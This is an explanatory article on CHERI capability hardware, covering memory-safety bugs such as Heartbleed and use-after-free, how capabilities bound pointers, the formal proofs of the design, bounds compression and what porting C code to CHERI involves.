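# CHERI capability hardware: bounded, unforgeable pointers and compartments for software and AI systems

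## Why ordinary pointers are dangerous

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a set of additions to a processor that changes how programs refer to memory. Programs ordinarily refer to memory by number, but on a CHERI processor they use capabilities, which are values that the hardware protects and that carry limits on how the program can use them. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a research institute in California, began the project in 2010. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes two aims, both of which respond to a weakness in ordinary pointers. The first is to protect C and C++ programs against many kinds of memory errors. The second is to let programmers divide software into many compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one gains little access to the rest.

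### Memory, addresses and pointers

A running program keeps its data and instructions in memory, a long row of bytes that are each identified by a number called an address. A pointer is a value that holds an address. Programs use pointers constantly, for example, to find the next item in a list or return to the right place in the code when a function finishes.

Ordinary processors represent both integers and pointers as machine words, the 32 or 64 bits that the processor handles at once, with nothing to mark which is which. A load instruction takes the number in a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), treats it as an address and fetches the bytes there. It works the same way whether the number came from the memory allocator (the software that hands out blocks of memory), a faulty calculation or a network packet.

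Suppose a C program has an array of ten four-byte integers that begins at address 1000. The array fills addresses 1000 to 1039, and element *i* starts at 1000 + 4*i*. The elements are numbered 0 to 9, so element 10 does not exist, but the formula still gives an address for it, 1040. If the program tries to read element 10, it will normally read whatever is stored at 1040, because the pointer does not record where the array ends.

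### Spatial and temporal errors

Spatial safety means that a program never accesses memory outside the bounds of the object a pointer refers to. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a famous violation. The web servers Apache and nginx, which in 2014 ran about two thirds of active websites, used OpenSSL. The encryption protocol includes a keep-alive message called a heartbeat: one side sends some bytes together with a two-byte field that gives their length, and the other side sends the same bytes back. Reduced to its core, the faulty code did this:

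```c
/* p: the bytes that arrived;  n: the length the sender gave */
char *reply = malloc(n);    /* reserve n bytes */
memcpy(reply, p, n);        /* copy n bytes, starting at p */
send_back(reply, n);
```

An attacker could send a single byte and put a large number in the length field. OpenSSL then copied that byte and whatever followed it in memory, up to 64 kilobytes, and sent it all back. The attacker could keep repeating the request to get more. Green (2014), in *Attack of the week*, traced the fault to one missing comparison between the length in the field and the actual length of the message, and noted that OpenSSL kept the server's private keys in the same memory. Engineers at the security firm Codenomicon, who found the bug independently of Neel Mehta at Google, tested the attack on their own servers. According to *The Heartbleed Bug*, they got secret keys, passwords, emails and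 business documents, and the attack left no trace in the logs. The vulnerable code had been in released versions for just over two years.

Temporal safety means that a program never accesses an object after its lifetime has ended. A C program reserves a block of memory with `malloc` and gives it back with `free`. After the `free`, the old pointer still holds the old number, and the allocator may hand the same bytes to another part of the program. Using the old pointer at that stage is a use-after-free:

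```c
struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);
s->on_close = log_out;              /* a pointer to a function */
free(s);                            /* the session ends here */
char *msg = malloc(sizeof *s);      /* often the same bytes again */
read_from_network(msg, sizeof *s);
s->on_close();                      /* jumps to an address from the network */
```

If the allocator has reused the block and an attacker has filled it with new data, the last line reads a function's address from that data and the processor jumps there, so the attacker chooses which code runs next. Most systems prevent data from being executed as code, so attackers usually aim the jump at useful fragments of code already in the program.

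Writing past the end of a buffer is generally worse than reading past it, as happened in Heartbleed. A function's return address is often stored near its variables, so input that overruns a variable can replace that address and make the program jump to a location the attacker chose when the function finishes. The Morris worm used an overflow to spread across the internet in 1988. An attacker may not need to redirect the program. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) gives the example of an overflow that reaches a variable recording whether the user has logged in, and sets it to true.

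*CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) adds a third property, referential safety, which protects pointers themselves from corruption and inappropriate arithmetic. In the use-after-free above, the stale pointer leads the program to the wrong bytes, but the attacker gains control only because, without referential safety, the program can then use ordinary data from the network as a pointer.

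Careless programming probably doesn't explain all memory-safety bugs. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes two in the Edge browser that had survived testing and automated analysis. In the first, the code correctly checked a position within a string, but a later step could change the string's size before the copy took place. In the second, the code took a pointer to a buffer belonging to a JavaScript object, then performed an operation that could run more of the web page's script, which could release the buffer. The first bug was easy to repair by moving the check closer to the copy, but Microsoft observed that a simple reorganisation of the code could bring it back.

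### How common these errors are

The most often quoted figure dates from 2019, when Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* put memory-safety errors at about 70% of the vulnerabilities that the company fixed and entered in the public CVE catalogue each year. The number came from a talk that year by Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer. *Introduction to CHERI*, by Watson, Moore and colleagues, cites his finding that the share stayed near 70% every year from 2006 to 2018.

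Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found the same share in 2020, according to Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021). The count, described in Chromium's *Memory safety*, covered 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Around 70% were mistakes with C or C++ pointers, and half of those were use-after-free. Microsoft counted everything with a CVE number, a somewhat different measure, which makes the agreement more striking.

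Chrome's newest numbers look no better. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), dated 20 October, lists 353 security fixes in Chrome 156. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counted 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs, together about 82% of the total. That figure covers one release and all severities, so it does not show that the old 70% has risen. The mix of bugs may also partly reflect what AI models are good at finding. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reported that, with the models' help, the Chrome team had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The vast majority of Chromium's code is still C++, so the underlying cause remains.

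In Android, by contrast, the memory-safety share of vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, as Schreyer recounts. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google credits its decision to write new code in memory-safe languages, above all Rust. The 70% figure therefore applies to large and growing bodies of C and C++, many of which remain, rather than to all software. Schreyer also cites Google's estimate that about 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks (attacks that begin before a fix exists) across the industry involve memory safety.

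### What process isolation protects

Ordinary processors have one strong form of memory protection. The operating system runs each program as a process with its own address space, and hardware called the memory management unit translates every address the process uses into a location in physical memory. It does this in blocks called pages, typically 4,096 bytes long, each with permissions for reading, writing and executing. A process normally has no translation for another process's private pages, so a stray pointer in a word processor cannot reach a banking app's memory. Using an address with no translation causes a fault, and the operating system usually stops the program.

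There is no such boundary inside the process. All of its code runs with the same address translations and permissions, so an image decoder can read the encryption keys and a plugin from an unknown author can overwrite the main program's data. Page protection did not stop Heartbleed because OpenSSL was allowed to read the pages that held the keys. Pages are also far too coarse to protect most objects. Hundreds of small objects can share a page, and page protection cannot stop an overflow from one into the next within that page.

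The standard remedy is to split a program into several processes, and Chrome does this about as extensively as any program. But as the Chromium project puts it, "the process is the smallest unit of isolation, but processes are not cheap." On Android phones, extra processes cause the system to kill background apps and browser tabs far more often. Chrome's network service, a large C++ component, parses complicated data from any site on the web and holds information about many sites at once. The developers would like to run a separate copy for each site, which would greatly reduce the harm from a break-in, but this would vastly increase the number of processes.

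Watson and colleagues likewise argue that current processors in general limit how many compartments a system can have, how often it can switch between them and how efficiently the compartments can share memory. They aim to improve each of these by at least a factor of ten with CHERI.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Ordinary processes don't enforce the principle of least privilege, which holds that each part of a system should have only the authority its job requires. The function that answers a heartbeat needs to read one message and write one reply, but in an ordinary process it can also read every key and password the server holds.

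Under the principle of intentional use, a program should name the specific right it means to use for each operation, rather than rely on any right it holds that happens to permit the operation. Software that ignores this principle is vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a more privileged program into misusing its legitimate authority.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, acts as a deputy for programs. Suppose a program requests 500 bytes from a file and passes the kernel the address of a buffer that has room for only 100. The kernel has permission to write throughout the program's memory, so the write succeeds and overwrites the 400 bytes after the buffer. The kernel can check that the address belongs to the program, but an address is only a number and doesn't show where the buffer ends. Watson and colleagues use this case to explain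 what a capability adds. If the program passes a capability for those 100 bytes, and the kernel writes through that capability alone, the hardware stops the write at the end of the buffer, even though the kernel holds other capabilities that cover the whole address space.

### From early capability machines to CHERI

The idea of combining a reference and the right to use it in one unforgeable value is much older than CHERI. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in work on how several programs could safely share one computer. Capability hardware followed in the 1970s, including the CAP computer at Cambridge. CHERI's designers count conversations with David Wheeler, one of the Cambridge pioneers, about CAP among their inspirations.

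Capability hardware then faded, and Watson and colleagues say it has had little impact since the 1990s. They note that past capability systems often assumed new programming languages or entirely new software. To avoid that, CHERI's designers fitted capabilities into existing processor designs, operating systems and the C and C++ languages, so that programmers could recompile most of their code with modest changes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work. By 2011 the designers had an early processor running on reconfigurable chips, with a small kernel in assembly language and no compiler support.

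CHERI is designed to defend against attackers who work through software. Such an attacker may control a program's inputs, as in Heartbleed, or some of its code, either because an earlier bug gave them a foothold or because the program loaded a malicious component. The design accounts for the second case. Its central guarantee, as stated in the 2019 introduction by Watson and colleagues, is that even "arbitrary code" running in one compartment cannot enlarge the set of capabilities it can reach until it passes control to another compartment. Version 9 of the CHERI specification excludes physical attacks, as Schreyer notes, and Arm likewise considered only a software adversary when it set the security goals for Morello, its prototype CHERI processor.

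## What a capability contains and how the processor checks it

On a 64-bit CHERI processor, a capability occupies 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one extra bit that programs cannot write directly. Half of the 128 bits hold an address, and the other half hold the limits on its use. CHERI has versions for several processor families, which differ in small ways. One of the newest is RVY, a draft based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any chipmaker can use. In RVY, every capability has an address, bounds, permissions, a type and a validity tag (RISC-V International, 2024).

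### The fields

The address is the location the pointer currently refers to. When a C program adds 1 to a pointer, only this field changes.

The bounds consist of a base, which is the lowest address the program can access through the capability, and a top, which is one more than the highest. A 64-byte object at address 8192 therefore has base 8192 and top 8256. Storing the base, the top and the capability's own address as full 64-bit values would take 192 bits, so the hardware compresses the bounds by storing them relative to that address.

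The permissions limit the kind of access. RVY requires at least these six:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Loading data from memory |
| Write | Storing data in memory |
| Execute | Fetching instructions |
| Capability | Loading and storing capabilities with their tags intact |
| Load mutable | Keeping write permission on capabilities loaded through this one |
| Access system registers | Changing the processor's privileged settings |

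Load mutable is the least obvious permission. Suppose a program has to let another component read a linked list without changing it. The program passes the component a capability for the first item, with the write and load-mutable permissions removed. The hardware then removes the same two permissions from each ordinary capability that the component loads through it, and so on down the list. The component can read the whole list but cannot change it, and the program does not have to make a copy.

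Software, not the processor, defines the meaning of some permission bits, including four of the 18 on Morello. An operating system can use them to record, for example, whether the program holding a capability may make a certain request. Programs can clear these bits but cannot set them on a valid capability, so a restricted program cannot give itself a permission that the operating system withheld.

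In RVY, an ordinary capability has type 0. Any other type marks a sealed capability, which a program cannot alter or use to access memory until an authorised operation unseals it.

The extra bit is the validity tag. Every register that can hold a capability has one, and so does every aligned 16-byte block of memory (a block that starts at a multiple of 16). The tag is 1 if the register or block holds a capability produced by legal operations, and 0 if it holds ordinary data or an invalid capability. The tag has no address, so a program cannot read or write it as it would a byte of memory.

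Standard memory chips have no room for these tag bits. Watson and colleagues explain that a controller in the Cambridge prototypes keeps them in a reserved area that takes up less than 1% of memory. Large regions often hold only data without pointers, such as text or images, so the controller arranges the tags in a multi-level table. A single 0 at an upper level shows that a whole region contains no capabilities, so the controller doesn't have to look up each tag.

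### Provenance, monotonicity and integrity

Three rules determine when a tag can be 1.

| Rule | Condition | What the hardware does on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | An instruction can produce a valid capability only if at least one of its inputs was a valid capability | Sets the result's tag to 0 |
| Monotonicity | A derived capability's base is no lower than its parent's, its top is no higher, and it has no permission that its parent lacks | Sets the result's tag to 0 |
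| Integrity | A capability in memory stays valid only if no ordinary store writes to any of its 16 bytes | Sets the block's tag to 0 |

In RVY, a program that breaks one of these rules keeps running but gets an invalid capability. The hardware raises an exception only when the program tries to use that capability to read, write or jump. An exception is a hardware error signal that passes control to the operating system, which usually ends the program.

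CHERI-MIPS, the first version of CHERI, raised an exception as soon as an instruction tried to widen a capability, while Arm's version clears the tag. Both approaches preserve monotonicity. Watson and colleagues note that an exception makes bugs easier to find, but that clearing the tag suits fast processors, which reorder instructions and work better when they can identify early which ones can fail. Even CHERI-MIPS cleared the tag without an exception when ordinary data overwrote a capability in memory, because programs often do this legitimately, for example when one function reuses stack space that another has finished with.

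Monotonicity proved harder to define than it looks. The project's documentation originally prohibited "broadening" a capability's rights, but Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues (2019), in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, pointed out that this left it unclear whether unsealing counts as broadening. They replaced the wording with a mathematical ordering. Capability *c* is less than or equal to capability *d* if any of these holds:

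- *c* has a tag of 0.
- *c* and *d* are identical.
- Both are valid and unsealed, their types match, and the bounds and permissions of *c* lie within those of *d*.

The ordering ignores the address, so moving a pointer does not change its rights. Unsealing falls outside the ordering and requires a separate authority.

### From start-up to a single load

Since valid capabilities can come only from other valid capabilities, the hardware must supply the first ones. When the machine starts, it clears every tag in memory and gives the first software one or more root capabilities. Together these typically cover all of memory with every permission. Some designs don't let a single capability allow both writing and execution, so they supply one root for reading and writing and another for reading and executing. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, which passes them to the operating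 system, which passes them to applications, and software can narrow them at each stage.

A call to `malloc` narrows them further. Suppose the allocator holds a capability for one megabyte of memory, with base 4096 and top 1,052,672, and a program asks for 64 bytes. The allocator picks a free block at 8192 and does the following:

1. It copies its own capability and changes the copy's address to 8192.
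2. It executes RVY's bounds-setting instruction with a length of 64. The hardware sets the base to 8192 and the top to 8256, and checks that both lie within the old bounds.
3. It can remove permissions the program does not need, such as execute.
4. It returns the result to the program.

Many allocators store their own records just outside the blocks they hand out, where the program's narrow capability cannot reach. When the program calls `free`, the allocator reaches those records through the wide capability it kept.

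The hardware does not detect where one object ends and the next begins, so the protection is only as tight as the bounds that software sets. If `malloc` returned its one-megabyte capability without narrowing it, for example, the processor would allow an overflow from any block in that megabyte into the next. The allocator sets bounds for blocks from `malloc`, and the compiler sets them for local variables. The run-time linker, which connects a program to its libraries, sets them for global variables, and the kernel sets them for the larger regions it gives to programs. Most of this code is shared, so few programmers have to set bounds by hand.

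Now suppose the program reads some bytes from the buffer. The load instruction names the register that holds the capability and gives an offset, and the processor adds the offset to the capability's address to get the address *a*. It then checks four conditions:

1. The tag is 1.
2. The capability is not sealed.
3. The capability has read permission.
4. base ≤ *a* and *a* + size ≤ top, where size is the number of bytes to read.

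If any check fails, the processor raises an exception and loads nothing. If all four succeed, the load continues as it would on an ordinary processor, with the usual page-level checks. The order of the checks affects which error the processor reports. A typical processor can test the bounds while it translates the address, so the check need not add a separate step.

A store goes through the same checks but needs write permission. The program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, is also a capability. Before running each instruction, the processor checks that this capability is valid and unsealed, that it has execute permission, and that its bounds include every byte of the instruction.

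Under the principle of intentional use, the processor checks only the capability that the instruction names and never searches for another that would permit the access. In an example from Nienhuis and colleagues, a bug moves a pointer from one variable to a secret key stored next to it. Reading through that pointer causes an exception, even though the program as a whole has the right to read the key.

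### Attacking a 64-byte buffer

Suppose a 32-byte encryption key sits directly after the buffer, at addresses 8256 to 8287. An attacker controls code that has the capability for the buffer but none for the key. The attacker also knows the contents of memory, including the 128 bits of a valid capability for the key.

The simplest attempt is to read past the end:

```c
char *buf = malloc(64);   /* base 8192, top 8256 */
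char a = buf[63];         /* 8255 + 1 = 8256: allowed */
char b = buf[64];         /* 8256 + 1 = 8257: exception */
```

The last line fails because 8257 is greater than the top. Moving the pointer to 8256 without accessing memory there would have been legal. C programs often create pointers just past the end of an array, and the processor keeps the tag set as long as the address is not too far outside the bounds.

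Next, the attacker tries to widen the bounds by running the bounds-setting instruction on the buffer's capability with a length of 96. This would move the top from 8256 to 8288, just past the key. Because the new top exceeds the original one, the hardware sets the result's tag to 0. The resulting bounds include the key, but any attempt to read through the value causes an exception.

The attacker could also write the known 128 bits into the buffer as ordinary data. The buffer starts at a multiple of 16, so its first 16 bytes can hold a capability, but every ordinary store sets the tag of the block it touches to 0. Loading those 16 bytes into a register as a capability also loads the 0 tag, and using the result causes an exception. Assembling the value inside a register fails too, because the instruction that joins two 64-bit halves gives its result a tag of 0. If the attacker changes one byte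 of a valid capability for the buffer in memory, the hardware sets the tag for all 16 bytes to 0.

The forged value and the genuine capability can therefore have the same 128 bits and differ only in their tags. Knowing everything in memory doesn't help the attacker, since CHERI does not rely on keeping those bits secret. The attacker could copy the genuine capability, tag included, with a capability load and store, but would first need permission to load it from where it is kept, and an attacker with that permission can already reach the key.

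RVY includes an optional instruction that turns data back into a valid capability. An operating system can use it when bringing memory back from disk, where the tags are missing. The program must supply a valid capability along with the data, and the hardware sets the tag to 1 only if the new bounds and permissions lie within those of the supplied capability. An attacker who has only the buffer's capability can use the instruction to make capabilities for the buffer, but not for the key.

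The same rules stop the last step of the use-after-free attack described earlier, where the program jumps to an address that arrived from the network. Network data has no valid tags, so the jump causes an exception.

### Pure-capability and hybrid code

These protections apply only to pointers that are capabilities. In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the compiler adds, such as return addresses and the stack pointer. Programmers have to recompile their software because capabilities are larger than ordinary pointers, which changes the layout of data in memory.

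In hybrid code, pointers are ordinary integers unless the programmer marks them as capabilities. The processor still checks each integer address against a special register called the default data capability. If that capability covers the program's whole memory, an access through an unmarked pointer can run past the end of one object into another, just as on an ordinary processor. Narrowing the capability can confine old code to one region, but the objects within that region remain unprotected from one another. Watson and colleagues see hybrid code as mainly for special cases, such as boot loaders, early kernel start-up and code that connects old programs with pure-capability ones.

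CHERI supports both capabilities and integer pointers, but each instruction is defined to use one or the other, regardless of the tag. An instruction that uses a capability raises an exception if the capability is invalid. If the processor instead treated any value without a valid tag as an ordinary address, an attacker could corrupt a capability and then use it as an integer pointer. Pure-capability programs normally also have an empty default data capability, so any attempt to access memory through an integer address fails.

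### Machine-checked proofs

A single instruction that broke the rules in some rare case could undo all of this protection. Testing cannot rule that out, because the guarantee has to hold for any code an attacker might write. CHERI researchers therefore wrote mathematical proofs based on formal specifications of the instruction set, which define what every instruction does. They checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step.

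Nienhuis and colleagues did this first for CHERI-MIPS, whose specification had about 7,000 lines. Their proof covered an early format with uncompressed 256-bit capabilities. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for Morello, including its compressed bounds. Arm's specification had 62,000 lines and covered 409 instructions, and its Isabelle translation had 210,000 lines.

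The main theorem concerns reachable capabilities, meaning all those that running code could obtain by itself. The set starts with the valid capabilities in the registers that the code can access. It also includes any capability that the code can load from memory through one already in the set, and any that it can derive by narrowing, sealing or authorised unsealing. The theorem gives exact form to CHERI's central guarantee, that running code cannot enlarge this set. If a sequence of instructions takes the machine from state *s* to state *s′*, then

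Reachable(*s′*) ⊆ Reachable(*s*).

To prove this, Bauereiss and colleagues showed that each instruction has four properties. Any capability it writes to a register must be derivable from those available to it, except in defined transfers of control to other software. Any capability it stores in memory must also be derivable from those available to it, with no exception. Each memory access needs a capability with suitable bounds and permissions, and access to privileged registers needs the corresponding permission. The theorem then follows by induction on the number of instructions. One of the hardest parts was proving that narrowing a capability never takes its bounds past its parent's, because compression can force the hardware to round a large region's bounds outwards.

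The work also caught real mistakes. The researchers checked weekly versions of the specification while Arm was still designing the processor, and found three errors that would have broken the guarantee:

- An instruction for narrowing bounds could change the upper digits of a bound, even when the requested bounds were legal.
- A branch instruction could modify a sealed capability, which would then become available to the software that handles exceptions.
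- An instruction that fills a block of memory with zeros lacked a capability check, so a program could have erased memory it had no right to touch.

Arm fixed all three before it sent the design for manufacture, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after a similar amount of preparation. That seems a modest effort, given that a security flaw in finished chips may be impossible to repair. RISC-V International now requires formal verification of any new capability format before anyone proposes it for the RVY standard.

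The theorem covers only one sequence of instructions at a time, so it leaves out interactions between processor cores. It assumes that the mapping from program addresses to physical memory stays fixed, so the operating system code that manages this mapping must be correct. It also assumes that nobody is using an external debugger and that two experimental Morello instructions are off. Those instructions can set the tag on any pattern of bits, which would defeat the scheme. One step of the proof relies on an outside solver, whose answer Isabelle did not recheck.

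The guarantee also stops when control passes to other software through an exception or a sealed capability, because the new code may hold capabilities that the old code lacked. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that one example program stays protected when arbitrary untrusted code runs around it, even as control passes back and forth. The proof uses the full Morello instruction set but covers only one sequence of instructions at a time.

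A proof about an instruction set does not show that a chip implements it correctly. Gao (2021) compared CHERI-Flute, a RISC-V processor design, with its formal specification and found several previously unknown bugs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) covers a processor for small embedded devices. In *COSMIC verification*, Ploix and van der Maas (2026) presented work on CVA6-CHERI, a larger 64-bit design.

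Müller (2026) warned in *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL* that even this kind of verification can miss weaknesses in a chip's internal workings. Instruction-set specifications do not describe timing, for example, so proofs about them cannot exclude attacks that infer secrets from how long operations take. *SCHERI* (2026) provides a separate proof for one source of such leaks, speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether the program needs them.

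## How bounds fit into a pointer, and what this asks of C programs

The first CHERI processors stored bounds uncompressed. CHERI-MIPS kept the base, length and address as three full 64-bit numbers and used another 64 bits for the permissions and type, so a pointer took 256 bits, four times the usual size. This kept the bounds check simple, but large pointers crowd other data out of the cache, the small, fast memory near the processor that holds recently used data.

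Larger pointers affect a program more if it handles pointers often. *CHERI Concentrate* (Woodruff, Joannou and colleagues, 2019) reports traces of about a billion instructions from each of four workloads. Loads and stores of pointers made up 19% of the instructions in a JavaScript interpreter, but only 2% in a file-compression program. When the researchers switched from 256-bit capabilities to compressed ones, many of their benchmarks had 50% to 75% fewer misses in the second-level cache. Watson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that quadrupling pointer size was "simply non-viable" for the systems they had in mind.

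### Bounds as an exponent and two mantissas

An object's base, its top and a pointer into it are usually close together, so their upper bits are nearly always the same. A capability already contains the pointer's address, so it needs to record only the bits of the bounds that differ from that address.

The M-Machine, a capability computer of the early 1990s, used this idea to fit a whole capability into 64 bits, but the size of every region had to be a power of two. An object of 1,000,001 bytes would have taken up 1,048,576. CHERI Concentrate, the format Woodruff and colleagues designed, is more precise. It stores bounds in a form like scientific notation, with a few significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that gives their scale. Bounds are exact for small objects and set in coarser steps for large ones.

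RV64Y, the 64-bit form of the RISC-V draft, uses a version of this format with three values:

- *E*, the exponent
- *B*, a 14-bit mantissa for the base
- *T*, a 14-bit mantissa for the top

Together they take up 27 bits. One bit shows whether the object is shorter than 4,096 bytes, in which case *E* is 0 and needs no space. For longer objects, the six bits of *E* replace the lowest three bits of *B* and of *T*, which the hardware then treats as zeros. The capability also omits the top two bits of *T*, because the hardware can work them out from the other bits.

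To recover the bounds, the hardware takes the address *a*, replaces 14 of its bits with *B* or *T*, and sets the *E* bits below them to zero. If *U* is *a* ÷ 2^(*E*+14), rounded down, the decoding rule in the draft from RISC-V International amounts to:

base = (*U* + *c*_b) × 2^(*E*+14) + *B* × 2^*E*

top = (*U* + *c*_t) × 2^(*E*+14) + *T* × 2^*E*

The corrections *c*_b and *c*_t are usually 0, but they are 1 or −1 when the upper bits of the bound differ from those of the address. To detect this, the hardware calculates *R* = *B* − 4,096, adding 16,384 if the result is negative. It then compares *R* with the mantissa and with the 14 bits of the address that the mantissa will replace. If the address bits are at least *R* and the mantissa is below *R*, the correction is 1. In the reverse case, it is −1.

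Take a 100-byte object at address 100,000. It is shorter than 4,096 bytes, so *E* is 0. Since 100,000 = 6 × 16,384 + 1,696, *U* is 6 and *B* is 1,696, while *T* is 100 more, 1,796. Both corrections are 0, and the bounds are exact:

base = 6 × 16,384 + 1,696 = 100,000

top = 6 × 16,384 + 1,796 = 100,100

Now take an object of 1,000,001 bytes. For objects of 4,096 bytes or more, the hardware normally chooses *E* so that 2^(*E*+12) is the largest power of two that does not exceed the length. Here that power is 2^19, or 524,288, so *E* is 7. One unit of *B* or *T* is therefore worth 2^7 = 128 bytes. Because the lowest three bits of each mantissa are zero, the mantissas can change only in steps of 8, so bounds can fall only at multiples of 8 × 128 = 1,024 bytes. The length has to be a multiple of 1,024 too, and the hardware rounds it up to 977 × 1,024 = 1,000,448. If the object starts at 1,024,000,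 then *U* is 0, *B* is 8,000 and *T* is 15,816:

base = 8,000 × 128 = 1,024,000

top = 15,816 × 128 = 2,024,448

The capability covers 447 bytes more than the program requested. On 32-bit processors the mantissas are shorter (10 bits in the main RV32Y format), so rounding starts at object sizes of a few hundred bytes.

### How allocators pad large objects

Those 447 bytes would be a security hole if another object began there. The allocator prevents this by starting the object at a multiple of 1,024 and reserving all 1,000,448 bytes. Compilers and linkers do the same for large variables. When a program requests memory directly from the operating system, CheriBSD (a version of FreeBSD adapted for CHERI) rounds up the size and fills the gap with pages that fault on any access.

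The step size differs between processors, so an allocator should not hard-code 1,024. CHERI provides an instruction that calculates the required alignment, and C programs can use it through two functions. One returns the rounded length for a requested size, and the other returns a mask for aligning the start. An allocator can also use a stricter bounds-setting instruction, which clears the tag if the hardware cannot represent the requested bounds exactly.

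Padding wastes little memory. Rounding the length adds less than one step of padding, aligning the start adds less than one more, and an object large enough to need rounding is at least 512 steps long. *Fitting 192 Bits of Bounds Into 128* (Chugh, 2026) derived a ceiling of 1/256, or 0.39%, and measured an average of 0.14% over 100,000 simulated requests.

Padding weakens CHERI as a bug detector. If a program reads one byte past the end of the 1,000,001-byte object, it gets a byte of padding and no exception. *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines spatial safety as a guarantee that a pointer to one allocation never reaches another, not that every overrun causes an exception. The allocator has to make sure that access to the padding is harmless, for example by not keeping its own records there.

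### How far a pointer can stray

Some C programs move pointers much further than just past the end of an array. The compression library zlib contains code that sets a pointer to the start of a 62-byte array and then subtracts 257 elements, which puts it 514 bytes before the array. The code later adds an offset large enough to bring the access back inside the array. Woodruff and colleagues tried a stricter rule that invalidated any pointer as soon as it left its bounds, and several programs stopped working. The zlib code alone would have affected gzip, OpenSSH and the image library libpng, which all depend on it.

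Between accesses, a CHERI pointer's address can therefore move anywhere in the representable region, the range in which the bounds still decode correctly. In RV64Y this region is 2^(*E*+14) bytes long and starts a quarter of that length below the base. For the 100-byte object at 100,000, the region runs from 95,904 to 112,287.

The corrections make this possible. If the pointer moves down to 98,000, *U* drops from 6 to 5 and the 14 address bits become 16,080. *R* is 1,696 − 4,096 + 16,384 = 13,984. The address bits are now above *R* while *B* and *T* are below it, so both corrections are 1 and the bounds stay the same.

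At 95,903, one byte below the region, the address bits fall to 13,983, just under *R*. The corrections return to 0, and the base would decode as 5 × 16,384 + 1,696 = 83,616. The capability would then give access to 100 bytes that may belong to another object. To prevent this, the hardware clears the tag whenever a change of address would alter the decoded bounds. Moving the pointer back does not restore the tag, so the program has to derive a new pointer from one that is still valid.

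The hardware must make this check every time a program moves a pointer. In the JavaScript workload, pointer arithmetic accounted for 15% of all instructions. Woodruff and colleagues designed a quick test that compares a few bits of the address and the increment without decoding the bounds, so adding to a pointer is about as fast as ordinary addition.

The programming guide reports that the format handles almost all the out-of-bounds pointers found in widely used software such as FreeBSD, the PostgreSQL database and the WebKit browser engine. The exact limits vary, so programmers would be unwise to rely on a specific one. Chugh notes that version 9 of the CHERI specification guaranteed out-of-bounds pointers 2,048 bytes of room below a small object, while the RISC-V draft guarantees 4,096.

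### C habits that break

Most of the other problems arise because C programmers have long treated pointers as numbers. A common habit is to keep a pointer in a plain integer, such as a `long`. On most 64-bit Unix systems both are 64 bits long, so this works. On CHERI, the `long` keeps only the address and loses the bounds, permissions and tag. Converting it back produces an invalid capability, and the first access through it causes an exception. The usual repair is to change the type:

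```c
/* before: the tag is lost when the caller converts a pointer to long */
char *copy_name(long arg)     { return strdup((const char *)arg); }

/* after: intptr_t can hold a whole capability */
char *copy_name(intptr_t arg) { return strdup((const char *)arg); }
```

Standard C already has the type `intptr_t` for integers that may hold pointers, so the repaired code still works on ordinary processors. Any caller that first stores the pointer in a `long` needs the same change. The CHERI compiler warns about the conversion in the first version, which makes this kind of mistake fairly easy to find.

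Some C programs assume that a pointer takes up 8 bytes. On a 64-bit CHERI processor it takes up 16 and, to keep its tag, must start at a multiple of 16. Code with fixed offsets into a data structure can therefore read the wrong field, and a structure packed to save space can put a pointer where it cannot keep its tag. Some programs also hide flags in unused bits of a pointer. Flags in the lowest bits still work because changing those bits moves the address only a few bytes, but changing a high bit moves it far outside the representable region.

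Copying a pointer byte by byte with ordinary stores produces a copy with the right address but a tag of 0. This can be confusing to debug because C compares only addresses, so the two pointers compare as equal. On CHERI, the standard `memcpy` preserves tags by copying whole capabilities where it can. CHERI's developers also had to adapt the sorting function `qsort`, which copies items as it rearranges them.

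The function `realloc` resizes a buffer and may move it. Some programs then update their other pointers into the buffer by adding the distance it moved. On CHERI, a pointer updated this way still has the old buffer's bounds, so it cannot be used to access the new buffer. The guide recommends recording each pointer's offset within the old buffer before the call and adding it to the pointer that `realloc` returns.

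Custom allocators, which get a large block from `malloc` and divide it themselves, need more work. Like `malloc`, they have to set bounds on each piece they return, and align and pad large pieces. While adapting programs for CHERI, Watson and colleagues found several allocators that put an 8-byte header before each piece, which left the piece misaligned for storing capabilities.

Watson and colleagues report that most recent C and C++ code needs little or no change. Operating-system kernels, language runtimes and some code from the 1980s that mixes pointers with integers need more changes.

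### Whole objects and single fields

A capability usually covers a whole object as the allocator or compiler created it. Many objects have several fields, however, and CHERI's normal settings don't protect them from one another:

```c
struct account {
    char name[128];
    int  logged_in;
};
```

The bounds of a pointer to `name` cover all 132 bytes of this structure, so a program that writes 129 bytes into `name` changes `logged_in` without causing an exception. The login bypass described earlier is therefore still possible.

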